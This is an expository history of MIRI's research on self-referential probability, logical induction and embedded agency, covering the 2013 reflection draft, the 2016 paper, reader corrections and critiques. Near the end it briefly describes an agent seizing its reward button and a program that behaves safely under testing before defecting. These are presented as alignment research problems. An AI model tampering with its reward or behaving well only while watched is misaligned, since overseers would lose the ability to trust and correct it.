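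### Why a language can't define its own truth

The draft offers a way around a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Suppose a language has a formula True that picks out exactly its true sentences. Then for every sentence φ,

True('φ') ↔ φ

where 'φ' stands for the code number of φ. Gödel's method of self-reference also yields a liar sentence G, which is equivalent to "G is not true". The formula above makes G equivalent to "G is true", and the two together are a contradiction. So no consistent language strong enough for Gödel's method has such a formula. Defining truth for a language takes resources beyond those of the language itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains. Set theory can define truth for PA, for example, but not for set theory.

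MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) includes part of the paper's introduction, in which Christiano and his co-authors discuss two standard responses to paradoxical sentences like G. One is to accept an endless hierarchy of languages, each describing the truths of the one below, and the other is to say that such sentences are neither true nor false. They found the second unsatisfying because the language can't express which sentences are undefined, and because many interesting sentences are undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

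Christiano instead kept ordinary logic and added a symbol P for the reasoner's own probabilities. These must be coherent, meaning that whatever the reasoner's axioms prove gets probability 1, whatever they refute gets 0, and P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). One LessWrong reader asked why you couldn't give ½ to everything the axioms leave open. Another answered with the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, which the basic axioms of set theory do not settle. Either choice is false, or choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false, or both are true. Exactly one of these must hold, but the axioms leave each of them open, so each would get ½ and their probabilities would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

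### Being right about yourself, almost

Write P(φ) for the probability that the reasoner actually gives φ, and P('φ') for the expression it uses to talk about that probability. The reflection principle is then, for all fractions a and b:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.**

The reasoner is certain of every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions.

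Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the LessWrong post that accompanied the draft, is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you know all your own probabilities exactly, you can't consistently assign this sentence any probability. If you give it less than 30%, you are certain that it is true and should have given it 100%. If you give it 30% or more, you are certain that it is false and should have given it 0%.

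The sentence says that you give it a probability below 30%. Under the reflection principle, exactly 30% works, and anything lower or higher fails for the same reason as before. At 30%, the principle makes you certain only that your probability lies in a range around 30%, such as 29.99% to 30.01%. You can narrow that range as far as you like without learning which side of 30% you are on. So you think there is a 30% chance that your probability is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is not.

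Christiano would have preferred exact self-knowledge but thought its absence a minor drawback. He told a reader that he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he writes code.

### The fixed-point argument

The same sentence helps show why suitable probabilities exist. Let x be the probability you believe you give it. You should then give it probability 1 if x is below 0.3 and 0 if x is above 0.3. If x is exactly 0.3, you don't know which side you are on, so any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph of these answers against x stays at 1 until 0.3, drops vertically to 0 and stays there. The diagonal line where belief and answer are equal has to cross this graph, and does so on the vertical piece.

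The general proof does this for all sentences at once:

1. Take the set of all coherent probability assignments that give probability 1 to the starting axioms. The set is not empty, any mixture of two members is also a member, and it is compact, a technical condition that stops sequences from escaping it.
2. For each assignment in the set, collect all the members that describe it correctly, meaning that they satisfy the reflection principle with respect to it. There is always at least one.
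3. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends the crossing-lines argument to infinitely many dimensions, gives an assignment that belongs to its own collection. It therefore describes itself correctly.

The principle uses strict inequalities because Kakutani's theorem requires a closed graph. If a sequence of assignments approaches one that gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, later assignments in the sequence do too, and the descriptions of them carry over to the limit. Exact descriptions don't carry over, because the probabilities in a sequence can approach 0.3 without reaching it.

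The proof gives no way to compute the probabilities, and no program could compute them. A commenter called Quinn pointed out that a program that always gives an answer can't even assign probabilities above ½ to every sentence Peano arithmetic proves and below ½ to every sentence it refutes.

### A week of failed versions

Christiano brought the fixed-point idea to MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012. According to Yudkowsky, the four future co-authors spent the week proving that version after version either couldn't work or wouldn't help a machine that modifies itself. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work. One commenter remembered that by then only Christiano and Herreshoff had the energy to come into the office. Yudkowsky thought Bárász had come too, but agreed that he himself had not.

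So two or three people in a room made the decisive step, after a week in which participants tried to refute each proposal as soon as it was made. Yudkowsky also credited their goal of building a reflective agent. Without it, he wrote, the week would have ended as "just another batch of impossibility results in the math literature".

Outsiders heard about the result four months later, on 7 March 2013, when MIRI announced it along with a second one, a probabilistic set theory in which every property defines a set. In ordinary logic that assumption leads to Russell's paradox, since the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't. In the probabilistic theory, the set can contain itself with probability ½. MIRI wrote that the new theory was powerful enough for ordinary mathematics. Two weeks later Yudkowsky mentioned only "whispers" of such a theory,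 which "could easily not work out at all". A reader later asked in the comments what had become of it and got no answer. Readers could check the first result because they had a draft, but they had only the announcement of the set theory.

### Errors that readers fixed

The thread under Yudkowsky's post grew to 168 comments. A reader called tickli found the worst error. The draft distinguished a language L from L′, which is L with the symbol P added. Its main theorem stated the reflection principle only for sentences of L, none of which can mention P. As tickli pointed out, this made the theorem trivial, because it could be satisfied by an assignment that uses only the values 0 and 1 and contains no interesting information about itself.

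Benja Fallenstein replied that everyone else seemed to have missed the problem, but the proof covered all of L′ and the statement was only missing a prime mark. With the mark restored, the trivial solution fails for a sentence equivalent to "my probability is less than ½". If you give that sentence probability 0, the reflection principle makes you certain that it is true, and if you give it 1, certain that it is false.

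Other readers improved the proof. Nisan supplied a textbook reference for the version of Kakutani's theorem it needed, since, as another reader noted, Kakutani's own result covers only finitely many dimensions. Fallenstein suggested using convergent sequences to show that the graph is closed, and Christiano adopted the change. Fallenstein also showed that the starting axioms could mention P, which the draft had ruled out. Christiano at first thought this would need much more work. He later agreed that Fallenstein was right but had no time to rewrite the paper.

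Abram Demski worried that the principle ran in only one direction, so that a reasoner might satisfy it by being certain of every statement about its own probabilities. Christiano answered that coherence rules this out and that a converse follows. If P(φ) were less than a, the reasoner would be certain of that, and would give probability 0 to the claim that P('φ') lies between a and b. So if it gives that claim any probability above 0, P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive.

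Vladimir Slepnev, whose puzzles had started the work on cooperating programs, thought the paper should mention this converse. He also found that the paper's argument against exact self-knowledge applied a principle to a sentence of the wrong form. Christiano posted an edited version in response to some of these points. Slepnev still felt that the group could get a stronger result. He would have accepted the tiny error if someone had shown that it was impossible to do better. Yudkowsky told him that the group had tried without success to strengthen the principle with ranges that include their endpoints.

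Three of the commenters, Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Qiaochu Yuan, were already on the published list for MIRI's next workshop, which began on 3 April. But tickli, who made the most important correction, was not on it, and neither were Nisan and Quinn.

Readers found another gap in the draft while commenting on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide by someone who had just worked through the paper for the second time. One reader couldn't derive from the draft's coherence axioms that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p". Several others tried and failed. One found that the proof of the draft's first theorem relied on this assumption, and concluded that it needed an extra axiom, which would make one of the existing axioms unnecessary. Like the missing prime mark, this was an error in the write-up that didn't affect the underlying idea.

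### Limits that no edit could remove

In the comment that reported the trivial theorem, tickli also made a deeper complaint, that the probability assignment is not definable in the language. Someone outside the language proves that it exists, and the language has only a symbol for it and infinitely many axioms describing it. To tickli this looked like a sneaky way of bringing back the hierarchy of languages. Restoring the prime mark did not address this complaint. The draft shows that a language can contain approximately correct beliefs about its own probabilities, which is weaker than defining them, and weaker still than defining truth.

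In another comment, tickli argued that such a system has to regard some of its own probabilities as infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction, and one of the co-authors agreed. Take a sentence G equivalent to "my probability is 0". If P(G) were above 0, the reasoner would be certain of that and so certain that G is false, which would make P(G) equal 0. So P(G) must be 0. The reasoner is therefore certain that P('G') is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. But because it gives G no probability, it is also certain that P('G') isn't 0, so it has to regard P('G') as infinitesimal.

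Armstrong found a limit that matters more for self-trust. Let G now be equivalent to "my probability is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. Hence P(G) = 1, and the reasoner is wrongly certain that P(G) is slightly less than 1. The reasoner can't follow this argument itself, or it would conclude that G is false. Christiano explained that this is because the reasoner gives probability 1 to every correct statement of the form a < P('φ') < b, but probability 0 to the general claim that the reflection principle holds for all sentences, even though that claim is true.

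This looks a lot like the Löbian obstacle, because trusting a successor's future conclusions also seems to take a general principle.

The draft also says little about ordinary uncertainty in mathematics. One reader asked whether the approach could one day give a probability for P = NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly. Another reader answered that if the axioms settle the question, its probability under this scheme is already 0 or 1, and the only way to find out which is to find a proof. Christiano's reasoner knows every consequence of its axioms, so it has none of the doubts that Deep Thought 1.0 would have about a long calculation.

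Gary Drescher, who had corresponded with Yudkowsky about decision theory in 2009, asked what would happen if an agent used the draft's probabilities to make choices. In his example, G is equivalent to "my probability is less than 10%", so P(G) is 10%. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true. Action B always yields 5. A is therefore worth 9 on average, so the agent should take it. Drescher found an assignment that seemed to satisfy all of the draft's conditions and still led the agent to take B. Under this assignment, the agent is certain it will take B and believes that if it took A, G would probably be true. It therefore values A at less than 5 and takes B, as it expected.

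Fallenstein had run into similar cases, which are versions of the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is certain it will take B gives A a probability of 0, and the reflection principle doesn't constrain beliefs conditional on an event with probability 0. Requiring the principle to hold there too doesn't work, because the agent would have to coherently imagine a world in which it takes A even though, by its own judgment, A would be the wrong choice in that world. Fallenstein thought that combining the draft with updateless decision theory would take new insights, and nobody in the thread supplied them.

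### Attention from mathematicians and philosophers

The draft reached well-known mathematicians quickly. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, MIRI's newsletter for April 2013, Luke Muehlhauser reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on it within hours. John Baez discussed it on Google+, where 26 people shared his post, and then wrote a longer article. Muehlhauser concluded that mathematics gets academic attention much faster than philosophy or technological forecasting. A LessWrong reader who had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically notable wrote that he was impressed, though he still couldn't see how the result related to AI safety.

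Baez stayed interested until at least MIRI's December workshop, and by then the institute was publishing faster. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, earlier results had taken "quite a while" to appear even as drafts, so this time the participants wrote theirs up during the meeting and in the days after it.

Christiano presented the work in the Logic at Harvard series on 15 October, and MIRI posted the video in *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson advertised the talk on his blog in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* (2013), and a commenter on that post matched the talk to a version of the draft dated 10 June.

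The philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore cited the paper as an undated early draft in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015). Her own solution adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's approach to truth, in which some sentences get no truth value. A paradoxical sentence may then get only a range of probabilities, at worst everything from 0 to 1, which is close to the kind of answer that Christiano and his co-authors had found unsatisfying. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (2019), by Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, starts instead from a procedure that repeatedly revises a guess about which sentences are true, so that the liar sentence keeps switching between true and false. The draft became part of the philosophical literature, but philosophers did not adopt its method as standard.

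LessWrong users came back to it more often. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) returned to notes from a year earlier after a local workshop in Seattle and looked for a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. Posts were still linking to the 2013 thread in November 2023. Demski later co-wrote *Infinitesimally False*, which tries to save a truth predicate by allowing truth values infinitesimally close to 1. It ends with a doubt much like tickli's, that the construction may only be a series of theories, each able to define truth for smaller ones but not for itself.

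### Whether it removed the Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky wrote in his original post that the theory lacked a version that a computer could run and a step-by-step account of a self-modifying agent using it. The problem was still open when Demski called for collaborators in 2024.

Christiano worked on the first gap in a follow-up report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, which MIRI announced in 2014. It proposed a tractable algorithm for a reasoner that doesn't know every consequence of its axioms. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, are computable processes that come to trust their own probabilities in a similar approximate way.

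## Logical induction: a 2016 result and its critics

Christiano's 2013 reasoner knew every consequence of its axioms, so it could never be unsure about a long calculation, as people often are. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asked readers for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. He knew of nobody with the computing power to find it in a reasonable time, and he gave each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%. The digit is not random, however, and when Yuan wrote, mathematicians had not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π.

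Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit of π that you have not yet computed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate this in *Logical Induction* (2016) with the 87,653rd digit. Suppose it is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is a logical truth. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so you have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

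The blog post *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) turns this into an objection to giving theorems probabilities at all. If the axioms settle a conjecture, its probability is 0 or 1 from the start, so there is nothing to learn. If the axioms leave it open, its probability can be between 0 and 1, but proving new theorems can't change it, because those theorems already had probability 1. According to the post, anyone who drops the assumption that theorems have probability 1 is no longer talking about probability as mathematicians have understood it for a century.

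The numbers that logical induction assigns obey the laws of probability only in the limit, after infinitely many days of thinking. Before then, a condition about betting makes them reasonable.

### Earlier attempts

A simple program can eventually assign the right probability to every theorem. It gives every statement probability 0, searches for proofs, and changes a statement's probability to 1 when it finds one. But the program is no help with a statement before it finds a proof, which is when people need a probability.

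The philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967, and Christiano in 2014, let a reasoner break the rule about A and B until it has proved that A implies B. That leaves open which probability to give in the meantime. Hacking and another philosopher, Ellery Eells, also wanted to weaken the usual argument for the laws of probability, which says that anyone who breaks them can fall for a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Eells noted in 1990 that the bookmaker needs to know just one logical fact that you don't, so only a logically omniscient person is safe.

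In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable process can approach beliefs with all of these features:

- They satisfy a very weak form of the laws of probability.
- They are never certain of anything without a proof.
- They approach certainty that every number has some property as the reasoner sees more and more numbers that have it, if they all do.

This ruled out any computable version of an otherwise attractive proposal by Marcus Hutter and others. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the last feature and kept the other two.

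Outsiders could follow much of this work. Garrabrant and others posted earlier attempts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, and the 2016 paper cites three more papers from the same year in which Garrabrant and various co-authors tried to make parts of the problem precise. But outsiders had little chance to affect the solution itself. All five authors were at MIRI, and most readers first saw the new criterion in September 2016, in a finished paper of more than 120 pages with an algorithm and full proofs.

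### A market in statements

Imagine a market that sells shares in statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of 40%. The market sets new prices every day while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove in n characters or fewer.

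A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, depending on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or 10n³. Until the proofs arrive, nobody knows what its shares are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling statements true or false that simple logic can't yet rule out from the list, and they work out the trader's net worth under each one. Their criterion is:

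**A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make its possible net worth unbounded above, over all days, while keeping it bounded below.**

In other words, nobody with limited computing time can risk a limited amount of money and gain an unlimited amount.

Suppose the price of a provable statement is stuck at 40 cents, its proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day:

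| Day | Shares so far | Total paid | Least they could be worth | Net worth at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.40 | $0 | −$0.40 |
| 9 | 9 | $3.60 | $0 | −$3.60 |
| 10 (proof appears) | 10 | $4.00 | $10 | $6.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $40.00 | $100 | $60.00 |

The trader never risks more than $3.60 and gains 60 cents every day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor. If the price were 99 cents, the trader would still gain a cent a day once the proof had appeared. More generally, if the price were below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on each of those days after the proof and gain at least ε each time. The price of a provable statement in a logical inductor must therefore approach $1.

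This argument applies only once the proof has appeared. The criterion is more useful when a program can quickly list many statements that each take a long time to prove. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. You can prove "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program on n, but that might take a million days. A trader can buy a share in one of these statements for 40 cents, wait for the proof, collect its dollar, and then buy a share in a later statement. If the market kept making this mistake, the trader could make unlimited gains while never risking more than 40 cents, which the criterion rules out. So from some day on, the price of the nth statement on day n is close to $1, however long the proof takes.

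Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could trust the next one before proving it.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can't prove either one alone. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one set of ten will be worth $10, so the trader gains at least $5. To prevent this, the prices of A and B have to add up to at least $1 in the long run.

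Nobody knows an efficient way to pick out the 7s among the far digits of π. If the market charged 40 cents for a share that pays $1 when a given digit is a 7, a trader could sell shares and gain 30 cents each on average, since about one digit in ten is a 7. If it charged 2 cents, a trader could buy shares and gain 8 cents each on average. So the price settles near 10 cents, as long as the digits really are that hard to predict.

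### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. List all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid strategy in time, it makes no trades that day. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
2. For each trader and each budget of b dollars, make a copy that shrinks its trades whenever it might otherwise lose more than b.
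3. Combine all the copies into one giant trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The giant trader can lose at most $2 in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, because it contains a fixed share of that trader.
4. Choose prices for day n at which the giant trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Over all days, its gains then stay below $1.

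The giant trader can't exploit the market, so no efficient trader can.

The last step uses a rule that raises a statement's price if the giant trader would buy it and lowers the price if the trader would sell it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only statements that already cost $1 and sells only statements that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

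Brouwer's theorem requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. The 2013 draft on truth had used a different fixed-point theorem and a tiny uncertainty about one's own probabilities for much the same purpose.

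### Properties

The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. The algorithm has the first 12. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow. For example, prices can't swing up and down forever, because a trader could exploit the swings by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The prices settle on values that obey the ordinary laws of probability and are never 0 or 1 for a statement that the axioms leave open.

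The results about accuracy come with conditions. Statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each block all true or all false depending on a digit of π that nobody can predict. Giving each statement 50% is reasonable, but after a huge block of truths, almost all the statements given 50% so far will have been true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove that average prices match the frequency of truth only if that frequency settles down, or if the reasoner learns how earlier statements turned out before pricing later ones.

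A logical inductor based on PA also comes to assign high probability to a limited form of PA's consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to PA having no proof of f(n) or fewer characters that ends in a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that PA has no such proof of *any* length stays below 1, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

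Self-trust connects this work to the Löbian obstacle. Very roughly, for any probability p,

**P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.**

If a logical inductor supposes that it will assign φ a probability above 95% next week, then under that supposition it assigns φ a probability of at least about 95% now. An agent that reasons by proof can't adopt the corresponding rule, "if I will prove φ, then φ is true", for every φ. The inductor can follow its weaker rule because that rule is about high probabilities instead of proof and truth.

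The rule can fail for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be the sentence "next week the inductor will assign this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor will assign φ 50% or more, then φ is false, so under that assumption the inductor should not adopt its later probability. The exact theorem handles such cases by replacing the sharp condition "more than p" with one that takes effect gradually as the later probability rises above p.

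The algorithm lacks some of the other properties. It wastes computing power, and users cannot direct it to focus on one conjecture. It is also not guaranteed to have sensible beliefs about counterpossibles, the impossible suppositions that functional decision theory relies on.

### Release and reception

MIRI tried to check that the result was not dangerous before releasing it. There was some reason for concern, since a good general method for predicting what programs will do could make AI systems more capable. The algorithm itself looks harmless. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and its search for prices alone would make it too slow to use.

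Andrew Critch, a co-author, presented the work to a general audience in *Logical Induction: Progress in AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk at the EA Global conference. Yuan, who had earlier commented on MIRI's 2013 draft, explained the work to mathematicians on 19 September on the *n-Category Café*, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. When a reader complained that Yuan's post left out how the algorithm worked, another reader supplied a clear summary the same day.

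In the 25 comments, the Fields medalist Terence Tao pointed to a similar idea by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which he said still lacked much of a rigorous framework. John Baez suggested learning from economists who study bounded rationality, or how people make decisions with limited time to think. Nate Soares, another of the paper's authors, replied that he was hopeful that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He also suggested reading and listed open questions about games, decisions and how to choose what to think about.

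The philosopher David Corfield had written about degrees of belief in mathematics in a 2003 book. In his example, you are 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off. A friend then tells you that the formula correctly gives the area of a flat ring when the height is zero. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Corfield was disappointed that the paper had so little to offer on how mathematicians form a reasoned opinion about a particular conjecture, often by relying on an analogy.

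The mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, answered that it could in one sense. If a program can quickly list two series of hard statements, and the nth statements in each are usually both true or both false, the inductor will learn to use one series to predict the other. Shulman found that interesting but doubted that many real analogies take this form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

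A shorter version without proofs, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared in 2017 at TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. An outside review of the research influenced a grant to MIRI that year.

### The forum dispute

One long argument about the paper began on Tumblr. The critic, who gave his name as Robert or Rob, was wary of logging in to the researchers' forum through Facebook, so Tarn Fletcher posted a link to his essay there for him. Vanessa Kosoy, who had developed a related theory of forecasting, at first assumed Fletcher had written the essay. Rob then logged in and defended it himself. The thread, *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, is now on LessWrong.

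Rob accepted the theorems but objected that the criterion is too weak to identify good reasoners. It covers whether a trader can gain without limit, but not how quickly the market corrects the mistake that the trader is exploiting. Even if you know that the market will eventually correct each of a million mistakes, you may not know whether it has corrected any of them by a given day. On day n, the algorithm has not yet processed any trader after the nth.

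He suggested stopping the list of traders at some unimaginably large number. This would destroy the paper's guarantees, which depend on including every efficient trader, but it would not change any price that anyone will ever see. So he thought that if the method was good, the guarantees couldn't be the reason. He also compared two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method homes in on the answer. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order also gets as close as you like eventually, so a criterion based only on the eventual result can't distinguish the two methods.

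Kosoy's first comment on the essay argued that most of its criticism came down to the results holding only in the limit, which is also true of half of theoretical computer science. In statistical learning theory, choosing the model that best fits the data provably works for a large class of neural networks, given enough data. Finding that model is computationally infeasible in general, so people use gradient descent, which is faster and works well, though nobody fully understood why at the time. Kosoy saw logical induction as a similar proof of possibility and thought that related, efficient algorithms might one day be found.

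A commenter called Alex replied that logical induction was more worrying than Kosoy's examples, because no computable rule can tell you how long to wait. The paper itself proves a version of this. Suppose a computable function told you, for any provable statement, the day after which its price would stay above 99 cents, 99.9 cents or any other level below $1. You could then find out whether an arbitrary statement φ is provable by running two searches at once:

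- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a day on which the price of φ is lower than it should be by then if φ were provable.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. Either way you get an answer, but no program can decide provability for a system like PA, so the function can't exist. Alex added that the paper's more useful results, such as the one about long lists of theorems, also hold only "eventually", in the same sense.

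In a later reply to Rob, Kosoy argued that the speed of learning has to vary, because neither a human nor an algorithm can distinguish two theories that agree for a million days until those days have passed. Another commenter explained why Rob couldn't have a single deadline for all traders. On any given day, the market gives a very low price to some true statement that is hard to compute, and some trader with that statement written into its code can multiply its money enormously. A deadline that covered every trader would require the market to price every statement correctly. The commenter also argued that doing well against even a few traders is an achievement, because one trader can do a lot, such as enforce consistency across an ever-growing set of statements.

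You can still limit how much each trader wins. Kosoy gave a formula for this, and the other commenter pointed out that the 2016 algorithm already has such a limit, although it isn't stated in the paper. With the weights in step 3 above, Kosoy's formula limits trader k's winnings to 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁺¹ dollars if the trader never loses as much as b dollars. With b = 1, the tenth trader can win at most $4,096. If it gains 60 cents each time the market makes a particular mistake, as in the earlier example, the market can make that mistake at most 6,826 times. Machine learning researchers often prove bounds like this, which limit how many mistakes happen but not when.

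The bound answers the criticism that nothing is known about the algorithm's finite-time behavior. But for the hundredth trader it is about $5 × 10³⁰, so it is useful only if the important traders come early in the list. Rob had said that the order was what mattered, and he thought a statistical method that sorts families of models by flexibility worked because of that order. Kosoy suggested putting traders with short programs first, since simple patterns are more likely to matter. Rob said he would be interested in the results, but that any success would come from the ordering and not from the criterion.

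Their views ended up closer than they had started. Kosoy agreed that the criterion was too weak on its own but considered it a necessary step towards stronger results. Rob thought the method of combining traders might well lead to practical algorithms. The other commenter, who used logical induction in research, doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like it, partly because finding fixed points is so hard, but agreed with Rob that the paper's comparison with ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models, was confusing.

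Alex's point about waiting times is a theorem, but it applies to any computable method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival with the same aim. Rob was right that satisfying the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day and that the order of the traders matters. These points don't make the result worthless. Before 2016, nobody had shown that a computable reasoner could have all twelve properties at once, and *Logical Induction* never presented its algorithm as a practical tool. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch co-wrote, lists much the same gaps. The theory still had no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no usable estimates of how much computation it needs.

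### Successor theories

A forum user called Diffractor proved that a market whose prices never change can't be a logical inductor. Even the prices that a logical inductor approaches in the limit would let a trader make unlimited gains if the market used them from the first day. One reader found this troubling. A researcher replied that it was puzzling but "far from damning", and described a weaker version of the logical induction criterion that does allow constant prices. As the researcher remembered it, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible theorem prover also meets the original one. Sam Eisenstat had done most of the work on the proof, but nobody had written it up, and this was still the case when someone asked about it again later.

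MIRI later came to see little use in publishing results like logical induction, but researchers elsewhere built on the idea. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) moved from beliefs to decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University. The theory's agent faces a series of decision problems, which may include bets on digits of π and games against other agents. It considers hypotheses that promise certain rewards if it follows them. To count as rational, it must, roughly, test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that keep their promises of high rewards.

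Suppose such an agent repeatedly chooses between 30 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. The ticket pays about 10 cents on average, so a hypothesis that predicts 50 cents from it will keep falling short, while one that predicts 30 cents from the other option is always right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents learn to value random and random-looking lotteries, such as this ticket, at their average payoff. They also prove a "folk theorem", a result about which patterns of play can last, for games between these agents.

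This makes some progress towards the theory of bounded rationality that Soares had hoped for in 2016, and it covers choices, which the original paper left out. It doesn't settle Rob's objection, because an agent could test a good hypothesis infinitely often and still take longer than a human lifetime to try it for the first time.

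## Embedded agency: publishing the problems before the solutions

Two years after the logical induction paper, MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2018) published *Embedded Agency*, a long account of what agent foundations had not yet explained. It appeared as a hand-drawn series of posts and as a longer text. The researchers added a paper version (2019) a few months later and substantially revised all three versions in August 2020. MIRI (2018) called the posts its "new core introductory resource" on the subject in the same newsletter that reported its decision to keep most new results internal.

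### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. The world may contain copies of her, or people who can predict her. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can alter herself, and some of those parts may work against her.

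AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a precise model of Alexei. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program ℓ bits long the weight 2^−ℓ. It drops the programs that its observations contradict and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the remaining weights. AIXI is uncomputable, but all the environments it considers are computable, so none of them can contain AIXI.

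Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally clear theory of Emmy, and they divided the work into four overlapping areas:

- Decision theory is about how Emmy can compare several actions when she will take only one of them, and which one she takes is a fact about the world like any other.
- Embedded world-models are models of a world that is bigger than the person modelling it, and that contains her.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor, or becoming a smarter version of yourself, without losing your original goals.
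- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from pursuing goals of their own.

Robust delegation includes the Löbian obstacle and the difficulty of telling a successor what you want. If programmers press a button to reward an agent, a clever enough agent will try to seize the button. Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent could instead use its current measure of value to score the expected outcome of each plan. A plan to tamper with the measure then scores badly, because the agent scores it with the untampered measure. Writing down the right measure remains a problem.

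In discussing subsystem alignment, Demski and Garrabrant show that testing can establish little about a program's safety. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, and an unsafe one prints 1 for a while and then prints 0. Among all the unsafe programs of a given length, the longest wait before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length. So if you can't understand the code, there is no computable rule for how long to watch a program before you can be sure it is safe.

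### Taking $5 when you could have $10

The clearest example in the decision theory part is the five-and-ten problem, which Benja Fallenstein had described in a 2013 technical note. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. This design looks sensible because you would expect no such proof to exist. But let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

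1. Suppose P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof that favours the $5, and it takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5.
3. The second half is also true. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false first part is true whatever follows.
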